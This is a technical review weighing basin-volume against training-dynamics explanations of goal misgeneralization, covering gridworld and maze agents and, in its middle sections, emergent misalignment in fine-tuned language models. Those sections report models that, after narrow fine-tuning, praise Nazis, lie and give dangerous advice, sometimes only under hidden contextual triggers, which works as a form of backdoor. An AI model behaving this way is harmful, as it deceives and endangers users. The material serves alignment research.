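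When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. An agent that already pursued red objects could earn reward in the second stage without learning anything about crosses. Brown and Young note that this resembles gradient starvation. In some runs where the goals shared a feature, reward did not drop when the goal changed.

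When two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agents' final preferences considerably. For example, agents often valued crosses much less if crosses were part of the second goal instead of the first. The researchers found no strong order effects when the goals had no feature in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. It represents the agent by ten numbers, w, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. Each object has a list φ, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and zeros for the other features. The agent's value for the object is

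v = φ · Sw

where S is a matrix of constants that all the agents share. It controls how quickly the agents learn to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. The probability of reaching an object is proportional to e^v, with a value of zero for reaching neither object.

The method simulates each stage of training by changing w to make the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal. A term with strength τ rewards some randomness, so the changes stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If there is no second object and the stage runs until the changes stop, the result is

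w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of its target. The formula makes the smallest change to w that removes this shortfall. Geometrically, it projects w onto the set of points where the goal has the target value. A second stage then projects the result onto another such set.

Suppose that S has no effect, the target value is 1 and w starts at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.5, so training on it next adds only 0.25 each to red and cross. The table compares this with other training histories.

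| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both goals at once | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Given a choice between a green diamond and a green cross, the agent in the second row would prefer the diamond and the one in the third row would prefer the cross. If the first goal were a blue diamond instead, it would share no features with the red cross, and all four features would end at 0.5 in either order.

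The fitted constants also reproduce the difference between the red-cross and red-diamond agents. If w starts at zero, the formula attributes 67% of the red cross's value to its shape and 33% to its color. For the red diamond, it attributes 44% to shape and 56% to color.

The constants in S act as learning rates, but they aren't evidence for the dynamics account. In the earlier linear model with two cues, the cue with the larger scale was both faster to learn and more common among random solutions. A similar overlap could explain why crosses influence these agents so strongly.

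### Order-blind and memoryless models

Brown and Young compared their method with an order-blind version, which ignores the order of the stages, and a memoryless version, which uses only the last stage. The table gives each model's average prediction error (KL divergence), so lower is better. For the first column of results, they tested the models on agents whose training histories they had held out of the fitting. For the second, they fitted the models to one-stage agents and tested them on two-stage agents.

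| Model | Held-out histories | One-stage to two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The memoryless model did much worse than the full model, so an agent's last goal is not enough to predict its preferences. But the order-blind model achieved 99% of the full model's improvement over equal probabilities on held-out histories, and the difference between these two models was smaller than the standard error of either. In the harder test on two-stage agents, the order-blind model achieved 91% of the full model's improvement.

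Part of the reason may be that order had little chance to matter. Order doesn't apply to one-stage agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a second object, 48 had goals with no shared feature and 8 had the same goal twice. Only the remaining 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature, the case where reversing the stages could be expected to have a strong effect. An average over all the agents can hide a large effect in this group. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

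The comparison is relevant to the two accounts because a posterior under a fixed prior does not depend on the order of the data. In the red diamond and red cross example, a Bayesian learner's average estimates would end at the values in the table's last row, whichever goal came first, if it started with equal, independent normal priors centered on zero and treated each stage as evidence that the goal's value is exactly 1.

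Gradient ascent gives a different answer from the Bayesian learner because it keeps only the current values. The Bayesian learner also keeps track of how its uncertainty about red relates to its uncertainty about diamonds. When it learns that the red cross is worth 1, it raises its estimate for red and lowers its estimate for diamonds, so its estimate for the red diamond stays at 1.

The order-blind model thus resembles a posterior based on both stages, and the memoryless model resembles one based on the second stage alone. The results count against a posterior that combines the original prior with only the second stage's data. A posterior based on both stages could explain why old preferences persist, but not why reversing the stages changes the result.

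A defender of the degeneracy account could allow for order effects by using the first-stage weights to set the prior for the second stage, but the forecast would then depend on where the first stage of training happened to end. The models also resemble the posteriors in ten numbers that summarize behavior, but Brown and Young did not measure the volume or degeneracy of any region in the network's own weight space.

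Each agent was trained with a single seed, so the difference between any two agents could be partly due to chance. The paper argues that the many related training histories make up for this, and chance is a less likely explanation for patterns averaged over dozens of agents than for a single comparison. But the experiment can't show how much an agent's preferences would change if it were trained on the same history with another seed.

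### Color, shape and the seed

The effect of the seed is known in more detail for the color and shape experiment by Langosco and colleagues. After learning to reach a yellow line, their agent usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and found that the software shrank each image before giving it to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time and the gems about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

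Ramanauskas and Şimşek used small 5 × 5 mazes with clearly visible objects in pure colors. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their seed, which determined both the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on 1,000 mazes for each pair of objects. An agent often crosses one object on its way to the other, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

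The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others preferred the gem. Most could still reach an object efficiently. Retraining with a different seed was therefore enough to change which object a capable agent pursued.

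The researchers attribute much of this to how computers store color. The agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green ones, so the agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that uses the red image goes to the yellow gem, because the green line does not appear in that image. In the green image, the green line looks just like the line the agent trained on. An apparent preference for color or shape may therefore come from which image the agent uses.

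Replacing the textured backgrounds with black removed most of the difference between the red and green lines. Roughly equal numbers of agents then favored each line, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preference for green over red explained 56% of the variance in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

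Another result contradicts the simple version of the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, so the line appeared only in the image's red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because the yellow line looks the same as the training line in the red channel. Instead, about half the agents pursued the yellow line and about half pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

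The agents may also have been responding to the green image. Some seemed to avoid green and blue lines, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest may have looked like walls. No goal object had appeared in the green image during training, so training had not determined how an agent should respond to one there. Its response could therefore have depended on its starting weights.

In a larger experiment, 512 agents learned to find a white line, which appears in all three images. Only one of them both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A developer who trained a few dozen agents would probably not see one like it, because at the observed rate the chance of finding at least one among 25 agents is about 5%.

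These agents followed color or a color channel, whereas shape mattered more to Brown and Young's agents. Object size may partly explain the difference. In the largest of the original mazes, the gem and the line covered between one and four pixels when visible. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so its shape was easier to make out. This would fit the finding that image classifiers rely more on features that are easier to extract.

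### What the experiments leave untested

Like the earlier splits between seeds, the even split between red and green fits both the basin-volume and training-dynamics accounts. On a black background, swapping the red and green images leaves the task nearly unchanged, and the usual random initialization is also symmetric between them. Solutions based on either image should therefore occupy about the same volume, which would give a split of about 50 to 50.

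Those results would favor the dynamics account if an agent's starting weights predicted which image it learned to use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test this, and their seeds changed the starting weights and the training mazes together. The one agent that preferred the white gem is no more informative without an estimate of the volume such solutions occupy.

The cheese experiment trained agents from repeated seeds and estimated the LLC for those same agents, but the reward eventually favored the intended goal. The study does not estimate how often agents trained with α = 0 learn each goal, and its LLC estimates for that case are too noisy to predict the result. It also leaves open whether the starting weights predict which seeds skip the corner-seeking policy.

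Brown and Young did not repeat the same training history with many seeds and compare the results with training on the same pair of goals in reverse order, so the size of the order effect for a particular pair remains uncertain. All their training stages also had the same length. A longer second stage might weaken the first goal's influence, and Brown and Young mention evidence from other work that extended training can overcome early habits. If the old preferences faded with more training steps but no new kinds of experience, the agent's goal would depend partly on when training stopped.

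## Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already had safety training, on coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions selected because they showed interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

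At least two solutions fit the fine-tuning examples. In the narrow one, the model writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before. In the general one, it behaves badly in many situations, including when writing code. The two differ on questions unrelated to code, so those questions are probe situations.

### Efficiency and stability

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examine why training prefers the general solution. They suppressed the general behavior with a KL penalty, an extra loss term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. They compared solutions by efficiency (how low the loss gets for a given size of weight change) and stability (how little the loss rises when the weights are perturbed). Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) summarize this work in *In-Training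 Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* and report that the general solution did better on both measures. When training continued briefly without the penalty, the misalignment became general.

Efficiency is related to volume through the prior. If the prior is normal, centered on the weights before fine-tuning, with standard deviation σ in every direction, its density at distance r from those weights is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²). If the general solution were at distance 10 and the narrow one at 12, the density would be about 3.6 billion times as high at the general solution for σ = 1, but only about 1.2 times as high for σ = 10. There is no agreed value of σ for fine-tuning, and the volume also depends on how much room there is around each solution.

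Stability under random noise is an imperfect measure of basin volume. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) show in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that small random perturbations raise the loss, on average, in proportion to the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) depends on how many directions the data constrain. Suppose one solution has curvature 100 in a single direction and is flat in all others, while another has curvature 1 in 50 directions and is flat in the rest. Random noise raises the loss twice as much at the first solution, so it looks less stable, even though its λ is 1/2 and the second solution's is 25, and a lower λ indicates a larger basin.

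The dynamics account also predicts that training will tend to reach efficient solutions, meaning those that need only a small weight change, because gradient descent starts from the original weights and moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In the earlier linear model with two cues, relying on the stronger cue took half the weight change that relying on the weaker one did, and both volume and learning speed favored the stronger cue.

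Training may favor the general solution partly because it fits the data better. General misalignment returned after the penalty was removed, possibly because the loss was lower in the direction of the general solution. If the narrow solution were a minimum of the ordinary loss, no gradient would move the model away from it, although noise could. If the model left because the loss was lower elsewhere, the two solutions are not the equal-loss pair that a test of degeneracy needs.

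### How narrow a solution can be

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a developer could fine-tune a model on a narrow fault without making it generally misaligned. They used data on code, law, medicine and security. Their KL penalty prevented general misalignment but also kept the models from learning the narrow fault. They applied the penalty to the fine-tuning examples themselves, so it opposed the behavior those examples taught.

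Mixing in ordinary examples worked better when the researchers removed refusals and chose answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. Models trained on this mixture learned the narrow fault, mostly without becoming generally misaligned, and stayed relatively coherent. The added examples raise the loss of the general solution, much as moving the coin in a few levels raises the loss of "move right". The result therefore doesn't explain why training leads to the general solution rather than the narrow one when no such examples are present.

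A model that seems misaligned only on the task it was trained on may also misbehave elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when instructed in a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 31.2% and 43.3%.

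The trigger doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

There are therefore intermediate solutions, in which a model behaves badly only in contexts that resemble the harmful training examples. Comparing only a fully narrow solution with a fully general one could miss the kind that training produces. A test with only ordinary questions would count many of these intermediate solutions as narrow.

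### Seeds and the timing of misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated this with a second seed. The models completed neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the insecure copy scored below the secure copy for the five open models where the difference was statistically significant with at least one seed.

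| Model | Weights | Shortfall, seed 100 | Shortfall, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Three of these models crossed the significance threshold with only one of two seeds. This is much weaker evidence of a split than the earlier results from small classifiers, because all the shortfalls have the same sign and two runs aren't enough to tell whether outcomes fall into separate groups. Seed 200 gave the larger shortfall in every case, perhaps by chance or perhaps because it gave all the models the same data order.

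The seed had a clearer effect on the order of learning. Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had fully learned to write insecure code before its truthfulness fell significantly. With seed 200, it had learned only 5.9% of the task at the last checkpoint before the fall. At the same point, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 0% of the task with seed 100 and 93.2% with seed 200. But all four runs eventually became less truthful, so the seed here affected when the broader change happened more than whether it happened.

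In the seven runs with significant general misalignment, models had on average learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. Developers could therefore often avoid it by stopping early. The 93% figure may be too high, because a checkpoint counted as safe if any difference was not statistically significant. Models trained on reckless medical advice all became misaligned on the same test, and did so much earlier, after about 39% of the training progress. Medical advice is closer in subject to the test sentences, many of which concern harm and safety.

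Each run made a single pass through the data, so a Bayesian learner might also have changed solutions as the examples accumulated. The learning-rate result is harder to explain this way. Fine-tuning GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate reduced its shortfall from 2.38 to 0.56 points while keeping 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. A lower rate reduces how far the weights move, much as stopping early would, but leaves the number of examples unchanged.

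Changing only the shape of the learning-rate schedule had little effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using five types of schedule. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. With 24 questions, the largest difference in alignment score within a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it was between 1.5 and about 4 points, so much of the original difference was probably sampling error.

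This is evidence against a strong dependence on the schedule. But every run started from the same model, and the loss curves were similar or eventually converged, so the schedules may not have produced very different paths. Runs with lower training loss were generally more misaligned, which again suggests that the more general solutions also fit the data better. Zhang and colleagues could also use the model's internal activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would elicit bad answers. Like the biases visible in untrained image classifiers, this predictability could reflect either volume or ease of learning.

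The largest differences between seeds come from inoculation prompting, where developers add an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behavior seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) with 90 specially formatted examples whose answers match Hitler's biography and about 3,000 harmless ones. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this suppressed the Hitler persona when there was no system prompt. But when the researchers asked the model's name in the special format and added the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine never identified as Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers. Changing the seed alone therefore changed how far the learned behavior extended. Like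 the earlier differences between seeds, this could reflect either basin volume or training dynamics.

The newest models tested in these studies of emergent misalignment, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were released in 2025.

### Changing the order of training

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on harmless chat. After 10,000 chat examples, almost none of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, and the rate under the Python-string prompt was 0.41%. The insecure dataset has about 6,000 examples, so insecure code made up a little over a third of the combined data. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of data in similar proportions, the rate under the same prompt was over 22%.

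This dependence on order favors the dynamics account, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments were not designed to use matching amounts of data or training. The order also mainly changed how often the model misbehaved, since both procedures left some misalignment in coding contexts and almost none elsewhere. Little in the harmless chat trained the model to act differently in coding contexts, just as nothing in Brown and Young's second goal trained their agents to lose an old preference for blue objects.

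An apparent effect of order can also come from an accidental difference between datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. After training on bad advice, the model realigned within 40 good examples and then stayed aligned when the bad advice returned. This resistance disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers, because the good ones had been much longer. They also found no consistent link between changes in behavior and the sudden rotations in fine-tuned weights that earlier work had reported.

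Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the order of training methods and measured the models' opinions afterwards. They used three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) and survey questions on which two demographic groups gave different majority answers. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce given answers. Some then received two further stages in either order:

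- Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers and reinforces those with above-average reward.

When one group's opinions were more common in the data, models that finished with DPO exaggerated the imbalance more than those that finished with GRPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that order matters. But in this comparison, only the final stage used unbalanced data, so reversing the order also changed which method trained the models on that data. That alone could explain the result.

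In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a preference for Democratic or Republican answers and then tried to remove it. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought the model close to equal agreement with both parties, whatever its initial preference. DPO on balanced data left the preference almost unchanged.

The DPO loss itself can explain this without any effect of training dynamics. DPO measures changes relative to a reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage. If two answers are each preferred half the time, the loss is lowest when the model keeps the reference model's odds between them. A posterior based on that loss would therefore preserve the old preference too.

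Models with similar final preferences could still respond differently to an instruction. Among models trained in two stages that ended up preferring Democratic answers, an instruction to pick the Republican answer changed 39% of the relevant answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, 14% if it had favored Democratic answers, and 2% if it had favored Republican ones. The training history therefore provided information that the final preference did not. However, these figures are averages over groups of models, and the strength of the final preference may have differed between groups.

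At a larger scale, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares both orders of the last two training stages, with one run for each. The gap between the two models was 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread across three seeds of one order. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to order, because it didn't measure the spread for the other order.

### What a local volume estimate can show

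Researchers cannot feasibly compare the total volumes of narrow and general solutions for models like these. Random sampling would practically never produce a working model even at the size of Pythia 31M, and the open models that were misaligned with both seeds have several thousand times as many weights. Researchers can only estimate volume locally, in the region around one trained model.

Estimating the LLC is also difficult at this scale. The LLC requires a model's weights to be at a local minimum, and *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) argues that those of trained language models are unlikely to be. Ji and colleagues found that, with standard settings on Pythia-1B, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the sampler enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the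 prior. They instead set an explicit boundary on the sampling region and studied one component at a time, such as an attention head. Other researchers have applied the LLC or related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. These models are still far smaller than those with the most consistent emergent misalignment.

The volume estimator in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* doesn't require a local minimum. One could apply it to a narrowly misaligned model and a generally misaligned one with the same starting weights and similar training losses. A larger local volume in the general model would support the volume explanation more directly than efficiency or stability does, but it wouldn't show that volume caused training to reach the general solution.

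The volume estimated around the narrow model could also include general solutions. If the volume is measured only on the fine-tuning examples, some models in that region may match the narrow model's insecure code but give misaligned answers to other questions.

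## How to build a decisive experiment

None of the studies above estimated how much volume two competing goals occupy and then counted how often training produced each one. A decisive experiment would do both and compare the volume-based forecast with one based on training dynamics. Researchers should record both forecasts before testing any trained network. Otherwise, defenders of the degeneracy account could choose a prior or temperature that fits the result, and defenders of the dynamics account could choose which part of the training path to emphasize.

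### The protocol

1. Choose a task in which two goals earn equal training reward, and list the probe situations in which they call for different behavior. Train a few extra networks on data that separates the goals, to confirm that the architecture can learn either one and that both kinds of network fit the ambiguous data. Decide how consistently a network must follow a goal to count as having it.
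2. Estimate each goal's share of the posterior with a sampler that never sees a trained network.
3. Use the dynamics account to assign a probability to each goal in each planned run. This forecast may use the starting weights, the optimizer settings and the data order.
4. Train many networks on one fixed dataset. Use separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, and vary the stopping time and the learning rate.
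5. Give each forecast the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what each run did, and add up the scores.

Pakman and colleagues used Wang-Landau sampling, which could estimate the volume shares because it explores weight space without reference to trained networks. To measure goals, one would replace test accuracy with the fraction of probe situations in which a network follows the proxy.

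A forecast needs λ for both solutions before training. An LLC measured at the end of training can't provide this, because the estimator starts from the weights that training reached. If every agent moves right, it gives no value for "reach the coin". *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives λ in advance for networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function. Under the paper's conditions, each hidden neuron in use adds half of (inputs + outputs − 1) to λ, as long as the network isn't too wide. For addition modulo 97, with 194 inputs and 97 outputs, that is 145 per neuron. The formula therefore shows, without training a network, that a solution using fewer neurons is more degenerate. Few other nonlinear networks have formulas like this.

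The experiment should also limit what information the dynamics forecast can use. Running the full training in advance would predict the outcome without explaining why it occurred. Equations for a simplified network would be acceptable, as would a measurement of which cue the gradient strengthens in the first 1% of training. If the forecaster fits the method to pilot runs, those runs should use different settings from the test runs. Otherwise, the forecast will only repeat frequencies already observed.

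### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose the volume forecast says that 90% of runs will learn the proxy goal, the dynamics forecast says 50%, and 50% is correct. A run that learns the proxy favors the volume forecast by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats (units of natural logarithm). A run that learns the intended goal favors the dynamics forecast by ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 nats. On average, the dynamics forecast gains

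½ × 1.61 − ½ × 0.59 ≈ 0.51 nats per run

Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to 6.9 nats, so about 14 runs are enough on average. The number depends on how far apart the forecasts are and on which one is right:

| Volume forecast | Dynamics forecast | True frequency | Average gain per run for the correct forecast | Runs to reach 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.51 nats | 14 |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 0.37 nats | 19 |
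| 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.02 nats | 339 |

An experimenter should plan for more runs than the average suggests. In the first case, 14 runs have only a 60% chance of reaching odds of 1,000 to 1, because at least seven of them must learn the intended goal. With 33 runs, the chance is about 96%. Only independent runs count, because ten checkpoints from one run, or ten data orders from the same starting weights, may share a goal for the same reason.

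Even if both accounts predict that a goal will be learned in 50% of runs, the dynamics account can still do better by predicting which runs will learn which goal. If it gives 90% probability to one goal in each run and is right nine times out of ten, its log score will average 0.37 nats per run higher than that of a 50% forecast for every run. About 19 runs would then be enough to distinguish the accounts.

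The volume forecast should also include its uncertainty. A sampler that is off by a factor of ten in the ratio of the two volumes could turn true odds of 9:1 into anything from 0.9:1 to 90:1, which correspond to probabilities of 47% and 99%. An observed frequency of 50% would then be little evidence against the degeneracy account. For most networks, estimating the ratio accurately enough will be harder than training a few dozen of them.

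### The one-dimensional coin problem

Levine poses a version of the coin game small enough to run the whole protocol on. The game takes place on a line, and a two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two possible moves). The coin sits at the right end except in a fraction ε of training episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right in a probe state where the coin lies to the left. The answer may depend on ε, the width of the network and how the input encodes the state.

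A theorem shows that the encoding alone decides a linear policy's goal. It rests on a result by Soudry and colleagues (2018), cited by Pakman and colleagues, that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin solution when a linear rule can separate the training examples. This solution is the weight direction that gets the hardest example right by the widest margin, and it depends only on the training inputs and their labels.

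To see how the encoding determines which goal the network learns, suppose the network receives two inputs, a constant 1 and s·d, where d is the number of cells from the agent to the coin (positive to the right) and s is a scale. With ε = 0 and a corridor of ten cells, d runs from 1 to 10 in training and the correct move is always to the right. The hardest example is d = 1, so the maximum-margin weights are proportional to (1, s). The output at distance d is therefore proportional to 1 + s²d, and the agent moves right when this is positive.

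If the input gives the distance in cells, s is 1, and the agent turns back for a coin two or more cells behind it. If the input gives the distance as a fraction of the corridor, s is 0.1, and the agent moves right wherever the coin is. Both agents saw the same corridor and correct moves.

The theorem describes the limit of endless training, which training can approach slowly, so stopping time can matter even in this setting. For example, when s = 1 and the only training state has the coin one cell to the right, a network with starting weights (3, 0) begins with a loss of just 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, it still takes about 40,000 steps before it turns back for a coin two cells behind it.

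The linear result also holds for very wide networks, under the convergence assumptions of the standard infinite-width theories. For networks of finite width, Levine lists the problem as open for every ε, including zero, even at width two.

An example with two hidden units shows how the starting weights can matter. Suppose each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, with s = 1 and ε = 0. Unit A starts with input weights (0.5, 0.5) and a positive output weight. It is active in every training state, so it learns to move the agent right. Unit B starts with input weights (−0.5, −1). Its weighted input is negative in every training state, so it gets no gradient and keeps its starting weights. When the coin is two cells behind, A outputs zero and B outputs 1.5, so B alone determines the move. The agent goes right if B's starting output weight is positive and back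 for the coin if it is negative.

One weight that training never changes therefore decides the goal. Both accounts predict the same frequencies (here an even split), as they do for the weight on an always-zero pixel, and you can tell which network does what only from the starting weights. The full problem is harder because it covers every pair of starting units, including units that are active in some training states and switch off partway through training. No solution seems to have been published by November 2026, although Levine's repository of open problems invites submissions and may hold newer work.

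The two accounts make different predictions when ε is small but positive. Suppose one training state in 1,000 has the coin two cells behind the agent, and B's output weight starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the full dataset at every step, that weight takes about 7,600 steps to change sign, so a network trained for only 5,000 steps still moves right in the probe state. But a dataset of 100,000 states contains 100 of these examples, which make the posterior probability of moving right in the probe state negligible. Because the two goals no longer have equal loss, this variant tests the stopping time more than it tests degeneracy.

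The width-two network has only six weights, so with a modest dataset, a researcher could draw millions of networks from the prior and weight each one by how well it fits, without a sampler that moves through weight space. The equivalent of 10,000 equally weighted draws would be enough to estimate a 90% share with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The network also imitates fixed examples, which avoids a complication of the gridworld and maze tasks, where the agents gather their own data.

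### Crossing tests

Researchers can also start each procedure from the networks the other produced. In one such test, they run posterior sampling from trained networks that follow each goal. If training had already sampled the posterior, the share of networks following the proxy should stay the same. If the share moves toward the independent volume estimate, training had stopped where posterior probability is relatively low.

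This test needs chains that start from both goals. If the two groups converge on the same share, the result no longer depends on where the chains started. If every chain keeps its original goal, the sampler may be stuck, and the result doesn't show which goal has more volume. The usual settings for estimating an LLC won't work here, because they add a prior centered on the trained weights to keep the sampler nearby, which would also keep each network at its original goal.

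The controls can follow the design in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (Lee, 2026). Lee trained small networks on modular addition, copied them partway through, changed one layer of each copy, and then trained the copy and the original side by side. With stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of the noisy sampler described earlier, the copy and the original received the same noise, so any later difference came from the change. A crossing test could run ordinary training on one copy and posterior sampling on another. If both copies change goals at the same rate, the cause may be extra training rather than the posterior.

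In Lee's runs, the training accuracy of the SGLD networks fell from 100% to about 20% roughly once every 1,700 to 3,000 steps, then recovered within a few hundred. In most of the collapses that Lee examined, the largest curvature had just risen above the stability limit of 2/η. If a network has a different goal after such a collapse, it may not have reached that goal by drifting as a posterior sample would. Lee discarded each pair once the training accuracy of either network fell below 50%, but too few pairs remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. A test of slow drift would need a smaller step size.

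The reverse crossing test starts with networks drawn from the posterior and trains them further with SGD on the same data. Peleg and Hein did something similar when they improved the accuracy of randomly sampled networks by training them, but they did not test goals. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sampled networks follow the proxy:

- If 500 follow it after further training, SGD does not preserve the posterior.
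- If 50 networks switch in each direction, 900 still follow the proxy, and SGD is behaving as a posterior sampler would.
- If none switch, the result fits both accounts. These networks already fit the data, so they may have had almost no gradient to move them.

In the last case, it helps to compare the sampled networks with fresh ones trained from random starting weights. If only half of the fresh networks learn the proxy, the same training procedure gives different results from different starting weights, as the dynamics account predicts.

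*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies how long a network can stay in a metastable state, which looks stable for a long time although a better state exists. A model started from a checkpoint in such a state converges much later, while models that start outside any metastable state are not trapped. The mean escape time follows the Arrhenius law from chemistry, so it grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. If the barrier is ten times the temperature, escape takes about 22,000 times as long as it would without the exponential factor. At half the temperature, the factor is nearly 500 million. If a crossing test finds no change after a million steps, the goal could be permanent or the escape could be slow, so the test should be run at several temperatures.

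### Checking the sampler

Samplers for neural networks have few guarantees. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that degenerate losses often exceed that limit. For example, with a loss of w⁴ and a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient step moves the weight from w = 10 to −30, and the next step moves it to 1,050. Noise that carries the weight far enough from the minimum can therefore make the sampler diverge.

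A sampler that doesn't diverge can still be biased. Elliott and colleagues note that SGLD with a constant step size differs from the ideal process in the long run, even when the loss is a well-behaved bowl. Along a direction of curvature h, the sampled variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). The error is about 5% when ηh is 0.1, but when ηh is 1 the variance doubles, so that direction adds 1 to the LLC estimate instead of ½.

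Small errors matter a great deal when one turns an LLC into a forecast. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n) × (average sampled loss − loss at the trained weights)

With 100,000 examples, an error of 0.0001 in the average loss changes λ̂ by about 0.87. In the free energy formula, that change alters the odds between two solutions by a factor of about 22,000.

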